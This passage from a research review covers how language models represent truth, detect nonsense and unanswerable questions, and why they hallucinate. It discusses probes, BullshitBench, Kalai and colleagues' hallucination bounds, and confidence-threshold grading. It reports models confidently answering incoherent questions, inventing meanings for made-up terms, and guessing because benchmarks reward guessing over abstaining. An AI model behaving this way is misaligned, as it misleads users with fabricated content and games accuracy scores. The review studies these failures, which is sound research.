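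The result counts against the idea that all three kinds of statement lie on one scale. If "neither" were the midpoint between true and false, the two directions would be opposite. If "neither" were a more extreme version of false, as one might expect if both were only degrees of improbability, the directions would also lie along one line. The models' hidden states apparently have at least two relevant dimensions. One could be truth, and the other whether the model recognises the names.

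### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides independent evidence for that second dimension. It examined Google's Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. At the last token of a name, some features were active almost only for names familiar to the model, and others almost only for unfamiliar names. When the researchers strengthened a familiar-name feature while asking about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

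A probe could use such features to identify "Staakess" as unfamiliar without assessing the claim about its location. In the three datasets this would nearly always give the right answer, since every "neither" statement contains invented names and hardly any other statement contains an unfamiliar one.

A better test would use facts that a model doesn't know about familiar things. For example, a model may recognise a city and a politician's name without knowing whether the politician was born there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest a related test, using facts that became known only after a model's training ended. If the probe also labelled these statements "neither", it would be detecting that the model doesn't know a fact, not just that a name is unfamiliar.

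### Fictional and invented statements in a follow-up

The same group compared invented names with fictional ones in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model's training data probably mentions Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but not the invented name Norminsk. Statements of both kinds count as "neither" because the study concerns truth in the real world.

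The researchers asked how easily 21 models would abandon true statements they had previously accepted. In one experiment, they put 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They called it a retraction when a model had accepted the statement without the added text but no longer did. The retraction rate is:

retractions / true statements accepted at first

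The median rates across the models were:

| Statements added to the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of the real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of the fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements disturbed the models' answers more than fictional ones did. The two sets of invented names imitated different spelling patterns, so spelling is unlikely to explain the difference. The retracted statements often involved rare words or names with several meanings, such as "Lima", which usually means the capital of Peru but is also a city in Ohio.

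In a second experiment, the researchers relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the three-way probe. The new probe rejected less than 2% of the true city statements that the original had accepted, less than 4% of those about medicines and less than 8% of those about words. This experiment changed only the labels given to the probe and left the hidden states as they were, so it can't show whether a model's internal representation of truth is more stable than its answers. To compare the two, researchers would have to apply the original probe to hidden states recorded after the model had read the 100 added statements.

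The study also ranked the kinds of statement by the probability the models assigned to their last words. On average, true statements ranked highest, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. The "neither" statements in the original experiments were therefore probably less likely text than the false ones, as well as less familiar. Earlier work on truth directions used negated statements to separate truth from likelihood, but the three-way experiments have no similar control for "neither". Such a control would need statements that a model cannot judge but to which it assigns the same probability as ordinary false ones.

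### Ignorance and nonsense

A statement can be "neither" for a model that understands it but lacks information about it. If a reliable atlas listed Staakess as a city in Soldovadago, a model could learn that the statement was true. More information wouldn't help with "Riga is located in yesterday", because the sentence doesn't make sense.

The authors' own account of a good probe covers both cases. It should avoid calling a statement true or false if the model could not have learned it, or if it "inherently" lacks truth or falsehood. Their datasets test only the first requirement. Four sentences would separate the two:

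| | Sensible | Senseless |
|---|---|---|
| Real city | Riga is located in Estonia | Riga is located in yesterday |
| Invented city | Staakess is located in Estonia | Staakess is located in yesterday |

A probe for unfamiliar names should pick out the bottom row, and a probe for nonsense should pick out the right-hand column. A probe for all statements without a truth value for the model should pick out every sentence except the first. The existing "neither" probe might do any of these, or something else. A probe that relied on recognising names could easily classify "Riga is located in yesterday" as false, because "yesterday" is a very familiar word.

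In one of the paper's examples, the two-way probe gave confident labels to some of the tokens in a sentence that made no factual claim, while the separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" gave the sentence no label. If category mistakes had the same result, abstention would be a better sign of nonsense than the answer "neither". But this was one sentence in one model, and it may not have been a category mistake.

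A method that works on one kind of unanswerable question may not work on another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a signal for unanswerable questions transferred between three collections of reading and factual questions. It also describes work in which detectors of models' errors did not transfer reliably across ten tasks. Nonsense differs from ignorance more than one set of reading questions differs from another, so the "neither" probe would need its own test on category mistakes.

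Such a test could also train a fourth probe, for nonsense. Its examples would have to include concrete words as well as abstract ones, because nearly all the inconceivable events in the earlier experiments had abstract endings. The researchers could then measure the angle between the directions for nonsense and ignorance, and check whether each probe still worked on sentences matched for probability and familiarity. Clearly different directions would be evidence that a model distinguishes claims it cannot check from sentences that make no claim to check.

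## What models do when asked a question that makes no sense

A model whose hidden states distinguish sense from nonsense may still answer a senseless question as if it made sense. Suppose a user asks how many kilometres Riga is from yesterday. To reply well, the model has to notice that something is wrong with the question, say so instead of giving a number, and identify the problem, which is that yesterday is not a place. A model can do some of these things but not others. For example, it might object in words that would apply equally to a question with a false premise, such as "Why is Riga the largest city in Estonia?"

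### GPT-3 and absurd questions

In 2020, OpenAI's new base model GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they were ordinary. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) asked it how many eyes his foot has, and it answered two. It said that the sun and a blade of grass have one eye each, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood the questions, it said it did.

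Lacker used a prompt that OpenAI recommended, which began with five ordinary questions and direct answers. A model that continues text is likely to follow this pattern and give another direct answer, even if its hidden states mark the question as odd. Lacker pointed out that other prompts could produce better results.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a prompt describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that when the prompt was followed by the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?", GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability of being the first token of its reply, twice that of the runner-up.

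The post's author then added more examples of both kinds of question to the prompt and tried new ones:

| Kind of question | Example | Treated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common and factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| About something physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
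| Category error | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 |
| Other nonsense | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 9 of 9 |

For the first four kinds, "correctly" means only that GPT-3 did not call the question nonsense. It wrongly answered yes to the question about Mars, but it did not reject questions just because they described something impossible.

Other mistakes suggest that GPT-3 relied partly on how closely a question resembled the examples. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" until the author added sensible questions that began with "how". It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", probably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

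GPT-3 also called half of the unknowable questions nonsense. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. GPT-3 still replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, a sensible question whose answer is no. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis concluded that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and noted that his sample was very small.

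All these prompts warned GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense, which makes the task easier. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post defending the model, explained why using rough guesses. In ordinary text, perhaps 1 question in 10,000 is nonsense, but after a warning a reader might expect 1 in 3. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

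The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the wording is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1, so a reader who starts with a 1 in 3 chance of nonsense, or odds of 1 to 2, needs a strength of 8. A reader who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 40,000. A superficial clue, such as the words "Obama" and "prime number" in the same question, might be enough for the first reader but not the second. Objecting to nonsense without a warning is therefore better evidence that a model understands the question than objecting after one.

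### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench uses nonsense that is harder to recognise because it combines real technical terms in ways that look legitimate. The second version, from 2026, has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. According to its README, the questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a blog post about the test, gives the example of a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, where "pyloric" is a medical term for the lower end of the stomach.

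Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response, and their average is the final score:

| Grade | Response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Green: clear pushback | Rejects the question as incoherent | 2 |
| Amber: partial challenge | Points out some problems but still works with the premise | 1 |
| Red: accepted nonsense | Treats the question as valid | 0 |

One question was about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a company board's resolution. Directors have fiduciary duties to act in the company's interests, but lawyers don't measure the intensity of these duties by the paragraph. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges graded the response red. Gemini 3 Pro received full marks on another legal question about invented concepts, for a response that began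 "There is zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning turned on, the same model called that question "magnificent", put together an answer from theories of psychology and signalling, and received no points.

Arena, a company that ranks language models and employs Gostev, published results in spring 2026 for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The share of questions that received clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%:

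| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

Newer models did not always do better. Anthropic's scores rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, but Google's fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models tended to score higher, although DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did far worse than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Arena infers that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and that this skill does not simply emerge with size or reasoning ability.

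In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5. It clearly rejected 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted 27. The headline figure of 34% therefore excludes the 39 partial challenges.

The benchmark contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test of GPT-3 was much smaller, but it included sensible questions and so showed that the model mistook some of them for nonsense.

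### Detection and the style of refusal

Letting a model reason at length before answering did not reliably improve its score. Arena reports that reasoning lowered scores for most model families outside Anthropic, and suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to try to solve whatever problem they receive instead of questioning it.

A blogger who analysed 8,000 of the published responses offers another explanation in *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*. The judges are told to give no points to a response that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. They must also consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which may count against long responses. The blogger argues that the benchmark therefore rewards a short, firm style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense.

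In 25 comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. It made Claude models' responses 47 characters shorter on average and other models' responses 155 characters longer. The change in length had a correlation of −0.379 with the change in score.

This only weakly supports the blogger's explanation. The correlation means that length accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes, and 155 characters is about 4% of a typical response from a model outside the Claude family. Accepting the nonsense may also cause the extra length, since a model that answers a question has more to write than one that rejects it.

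The blogger also searched the 3,242 responses with a red grade for phrases such as "not a real concept", and found them in 194, or 6%. These responses had apparently identified a problem but got the same grade as responses that identified none. The search would miss objections worded differently, and it could count responses that call a term "not standard" without identifying it as meaningless. Giving each of the 194 responses one point would raise Google's average score from 0.63 to 0.68 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36, so they explain little of the gap between developers.

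Gostev does not appear to have published a reply. According to his README, the benchmark measures whether models detect nonsense, call it out clearly and avoid confidently continuing with it. Grading only what the user sees fits that purpose, although some of the project's charts are misleadingly titled "Detection Rate". The blogger accepts there is a good case for grading this way. A patient who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a treatment plan could come to harm even if the model mentioned that the term was unusual.

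The judges add some uncertainty too. Arena says they agree about 80% of the time, while the blogger found that they were not unanimous on 30% of responses. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the other two judges did, but the Claude judge did not favour Anthropic's models. The blogger disclosed doing the analysis with Claude Code, which runs on models from the family at the top of the ranking.

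### Judging a question and answering it

A red grade on BullshitBench usually can't show whether the model missed the nonsense or noticed it and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) investigated this by giving models the same faulty questions with different instructions.

About 100 university students supplied science questions containing natural errors, such as contradictory conditions or missing information. The researchers removed questions with obvious faults, and two annotators then judged each remaining one independently. The test used 1,000 questions that both annotators considered unanswerable as written, 125 from each of eight disciplines. There were three instructions:

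1. Answer the question.
2. Answer the question, but explain what prevents a valid answer if there is a problem.
3. Say whether the question has an issue that prevents a valid answer, and explain why.

The table gives the percentage of faulty questions that each model recognised:

| Model | Answer | Answer, with a hint | Judge the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
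| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

Ahn and colleagues examined 646 questions that GPT-4 judged faulty but answered without objection. In one, a pile of playing cards contains 543 clubs, and Jake takes 561 clubs from it and returns 111. When asked to judge the question, GPT-4 identified that Jake could not hold more clubs than there were. When asked for an answer, it calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. In about 35% of the failures, the model did the arithmetic like this without checking whether the situation was possible.

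In about 25% of cases, GPT-4 answered a valid part of the question and ignored the rest. For example, it explained the role of enthalpy in metalworking without correcting the claim that quenching and tempering are the same process. In another 12%, it gave a helpful-looking answer to an incoherent question. Training that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance may encourage such answers.

The high scores for judging may be misleading because all the test questions were faulty. A model that reported an issue every time would score 100%, and Gemma 3 came fairly close to doing that when Lee asked it to label contradictions and paradoxes. Asking whether a question has an issue also makes an issue seem more likely, as the warnings to GPT-3 did. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the models were readier to object, not because they had knowledge they failed to use.

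A training experiment gives better evidence that the models had usable knowledge. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen on its own answers and judgments for 14,408 other questions, teaching it to decide first whether to diagnose a question or answer it. When only asked to answer, the retrained model recognised 67.8% of the faulty questions, up from 10.8%. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult but valid science questions, hardly changed (33.9% compared with 34.2%), so it had not just learned to reject everything. This fits Du and Hu's finding that answerable and unanswerable questions can be told apart from a model's hidden states even when the model answers both.

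A second version, trained on responses from GPT, tried to diagnose 54% of the faulty questions. It also raised false alarms on 20% of the GPQA questions and 32% of another set of valid questions, though it usually went on to answer them. The four models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and results on BullshitBench suggest that some later models object much more readily.

### Finding sense in odd sentences

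Objecting is not always the best response, because a sentence that seems senseless on its own may make sense in context. A novelist could write "Riga is located in yesterday" to mean that the city lives in the past.

Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from five collections that other researchers had built to be implausible, impossible or nonsensical. Two small assistants, Phi 4 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, wrote a context in which each sentence could make sense. Sixteen people then rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then in context:

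| Context written by | Average rating alone | Average rating in context | How often the context helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 3.87 | 5.33 | 72.7% |
| Llama | 3.85 | 5.38 | 76.4% |

Two raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 without context. Llama generated a context in which flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait seem to run, and the rating rose to 6. Neither model produced a context that made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall." Of the five collections of sentences, the one with category mistakes such as "Tina is fired by the radius" received the lowest rating most often, both with and without context.

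Olsen and Padó report that people found 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical when shown alone, and 24.5% when shown in context. These figures apparently include any sentence that even one rater scored as 1, since only 56 of the 800 ratings in context were that low. Agreement between raters was weak, with a correlation of about 0.16. The experiment had no irrelevant contexts for comparison, so ratings may have risen partly because people had just read an explanation meant to help.

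When Phi and Llama rated the sentences without a context, they gave lower ratings than people did. Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2. Yet both could usually write a context that made a sentence more sensible to people. The models' handling of odd sentences depended heavily on the task, as it did with the faulty science questions.

Some of the contexts were invented. In one, "Small bush wins no more" was a poker expression, although Olsen and Padó found no instance of it online. Gemini similarly invented a definition for "fiduciary intensity" and continued its answer. Inventing a meaning is reasonable when someone asks for a possible context, but it misleads a user who wants facts. An assistant could avoid this by saying that a phrase has no established meaning before suggesting one.

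### Identifying the kind of fault

These tests measure different combinations of the three abilities:

| Test | Noticing a problem | Choosing to object | Separating false from senseless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacker's questions to GPT-3 | Only if the model objects | Yes | No |
| The "yo be real" prompts | Yes | No, because the prompt asks for it | No |
| Davis's three options | Yes | No, because the prompt asks for it | No, but it separates unknown from senseless |
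| BullshitBench | Only if the model objects | Yes | No |
| Faulty science questions, answering | Only if the model objects | Yes | No |
| Faulty science questions, judging | Yes | No, because the prompt asks for it | No |
| Ratings of odd sentences | Yes | No, because the prompt asks for it | No |

BullshitBench groups together faults that the earlier experiments separated. A question about an invented legal framework resembles the statements about Staakess, because the framework might have existed but doesn't. A question that applies a part of the stomach to a database is closer to a category mistake. A model can get full marks for rejecting either question without recognising the difference.

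The science questions have more useful labels. Ahn and colleagues classified about 28% of their full collection as nonsensical and 12% as containing incorrect information. The rest had inconsistencies or missing information. But in their main results, they counted only whether a model recognised a problem. Researchers could use the same labels to check whether the model also identified the right kind of problem.

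A more direct test would ask why Riga is the largest city in Latvia, which is a valid question, and why it is the largest city in Estonia, which has a false premise. It would also ask why Riga is the largest city in yesterday, which is a category mistake, and why Staakess is the largest city in Marbate, which uses invented names. Graders would score whether each model objects and how well it explains its answer. The test would also need to cover many other topics, so that a model could not succeed just by knowing about Riga.

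Such graders would face the philosophical dispute about category mistakes. In the discussion of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a commenter asked a later version of GPT-3 whether judicial precedents are measured in feet or in metres. It replied that they are measured in neither. When the commenter asked whether to connect a mercury thermometer to a laptop with a USB cable or an Ethernet cable, it replied "yo be real". The first reply denies the premise as if it were false, and the second dismisses the question as nonsense. If Magidor is right that category mistakes have truth values, the denial is true. If Ryle is right that they are neither true nor false, the denial is as absurd as the premise, although most people would still find it helpful.

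## Calibration and why models state plausible falsehoods

Language models' mistakes are usually false statements rather than nonsensical ones. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all real dates but all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. It argues that next-word training produces them and that they persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". The claim about training depends on calibration.

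### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. To measure it, researchers group claims by confidence and count how many in each group are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each make 300 claims:

| Confidence | Claims | True claims, first model | True claims, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
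| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |

The first model is calibrated and the second is overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For the second model, it is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.15.

A model can be calibrated without separating true claims from false ones. If half of a set of claims are true, a model that gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the expected score is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, and 0.25 for either 50% or 90%.

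### Three probabilities that can be calibrated

Researchers have checked the calibration of three different probabilities:

| Probability | How researchers obtain it | What calibration means |
|---|---|---|
| That a token comes next | Read it from the model's output | Tokens given 20% come next 20% of the time |
| That a sampled answer has a certain meaning | Sample many answers and group those that mean the same | When the largest group contains 70% of the samples, it is right 70% of the time |
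| That a claim is true | Ask the model for a percentage, or ask whether the claim is true and read the probability of "yes" | Claims given 70% are true 70% of the time |

The grouping is necessary because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but the same answer. An older idea is to ask a model whether its own answer is true. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues introduced this in 2022, along with an extra output trained to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question.

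Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that these probabilities need not agree, even in an ideal model. If a model always guesses "heads" for the biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, its sampled answers are all the same, which looks like complete confidence. But it should still answer 60% if asked how likely the guess is to be right.

The share of samples that agree can also be lower than the probability that the majority answer is correct. Wagner and Abend point out that when judges make independent mistakes, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-no question correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

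On these grounds, Wagner and Abend criticise studies that treat the probability of generating an answer as confidence in it. One is *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a minimum hallucination rate for models that are calibrated, meaning that they match the probabilities of text. Wagner and Abend object that a model meant to answer accurately has no reason to be calibrated in this sense. That is a good objection to calibration as a goal for assistants, but it does not affect the proof, which applies only to models that are calibrated. Kalai and his later co-authors accept that a model that never hallucinates would have to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

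### From generating text to judging it

The 2025 paper extends the earlier proof by comparing two tasks. One is generating valid statements, and the other, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, is labelling given statements as valid or erroneous. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors at all, and they consider only plausible statements. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. The argument then has three steps:

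1. Make a test in which half the examples are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are errors, each equally likely.
2. Use the language model's probabilities to take the test. Label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise.
3. Work out what each mistake on the test implies about the text the model generates.

If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

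If the model labels valid statements as errors, it has given them low probabilities. A calibrated model gives all its low-probability statements, taken together, about the total probability that such statements have in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must belong to errors. The result is:

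generated errors ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the probability cut-off and how often real text does. Such a cut-off separates true statements from false ones poorly, and the formula uses its mistakes to calculate a minimum rate of generated errors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, but the training data happens to include only 800 of them. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 wrong ones. One model has memorized the 800 birthdays and guesses evenly among the 365 dates for everyone else. Another mentions only the 800 birthdays it has seen.

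| | Model that guesses | Model that only repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Is-It-Valid mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0% | 20% |
| Minimum rate of generated errors | 19.7% | none |
| Actual rate of generated errors | 19.9% | 0% |

Both models fail to recognise the 200 birthdays they never saw, which make up a tenth of the test. The guessing model must make errors because it mentions those 200 people as often as real text does. The repeating model avoids errors by never mentioning them, so it gives some true statements a probability of zero. Next-word training penalises this heavily because those statements have infinite surprisal. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training should keep δ small.

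The result doesn't mean that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of text.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows how many facts a model's training text leaves out, so Kalai and colleagues estimate the number with a method of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far. For example, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave.

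For arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict, they prove that with at least 99% probability:

generated errors ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that appear exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and s = 0.20, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% for a calibrated model. The paper's summary rounds this to "at least 20%". With only 10,000 examples, the third term rises to 0.90, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

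The number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others the model never saw. The model may have memorized the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The 2023 paper had proved a similar limit without allowing for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer. *Innovation* (2026) restates that result as a hallucination rate roughly equal to the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training text.

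The theory explains why models rarely get capitals wrong, since text mentions those many times. It explains less well why models have often invented book and article references, since real publications tend to be mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute these errors to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. Poor models can also fail where a clear rule exists. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one.

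### Nonsense and plausible errors

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and leave nonsense out of their main analysis, remarking that the best models rarely generate it. They then show that the same formula holds when each string is classed as valid, a plausible error or nonsensical. In this extension, generated nonsense counts as an error, but the Is-It-Valid test still contains no nonsense.

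The extended formula bounds only the combined rate of false and nonsensical statements. In the birthday example, at least 19.7% of a calibrated model's statements would be errors, whether those errors were wrong dates or nonsense such as "born on purple". So the formula alone does not explain why models make plausible mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues argue that base models make few grammar and spelling errors because the same patterns recur throughout the training text, whereas an obscure birthday may appear once or never. The same reasoning suggests that a model can learn what kind of answer fits without learning the right answer. Every mention of a birthday shows that birthdays are dates, even if none gives a particular person's birthday. Many sentences show that "is located in" precedes a place, but only sentences about Riga show which place is right for Riga. A model with gaps in its knowledge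 should therefore write "Riga is located in Estonia" much more often than "Riga is located in yesterday".

This prediction is about how often each kind of error appears, and a model that gave nonsense a very low probability would satisfy it. Calibrated confidence in truth would not separate the two sentences either, because neither is true and both should get a probability close to zero. Some output is also hard to classify, such as Gemini's scoring system for "fiduciary intensity", which was fluent and looked plausible but answered a question that made no sense.

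### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train assistants partly to reduce errors of this kind, but the second half of the argument is that some remain because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

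Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column subtracts the errors from the right answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
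| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini if accuracy is the only measure, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier score was lower because of abstentions rather than less knowledge.

These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing. The explanation also requires that such scores influence how developers train their models, and the results don't show how much they do.

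### When to answer under a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. For a model that is 80% confident:

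| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. The scheme penalises all wrong answers equally, unlike scores that depend on how far an answer is from the truth.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated confidence thresholds. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by never answering.

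In another test of a simple way to reduce errors, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the method, even though it made the model more reliable.

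Smaller models seem to respond to being given the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of assistant training. At a threshold of 75%, adding the instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have increased it. Without the instruction, some versions made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

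Lack of self-knowledge cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs its confidence against the consequences of an error.

### Calibration before and after assistant training

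OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 assigned well-calibrated probabilities to its answers on multiple-choice questions. The model was much less calibrated after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards for its answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that assistants looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Some of the lost calibration may therefore be easy to restore.

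In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined the spread of models' answers by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with less than 1 billion parameters. Many of the assistant models were not, and they were usually overconfident.

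Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why next-word training has this effect. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would be an easy way to improve its predictions, so training should find it. To make this change, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they have only partial proofs that training finds them.

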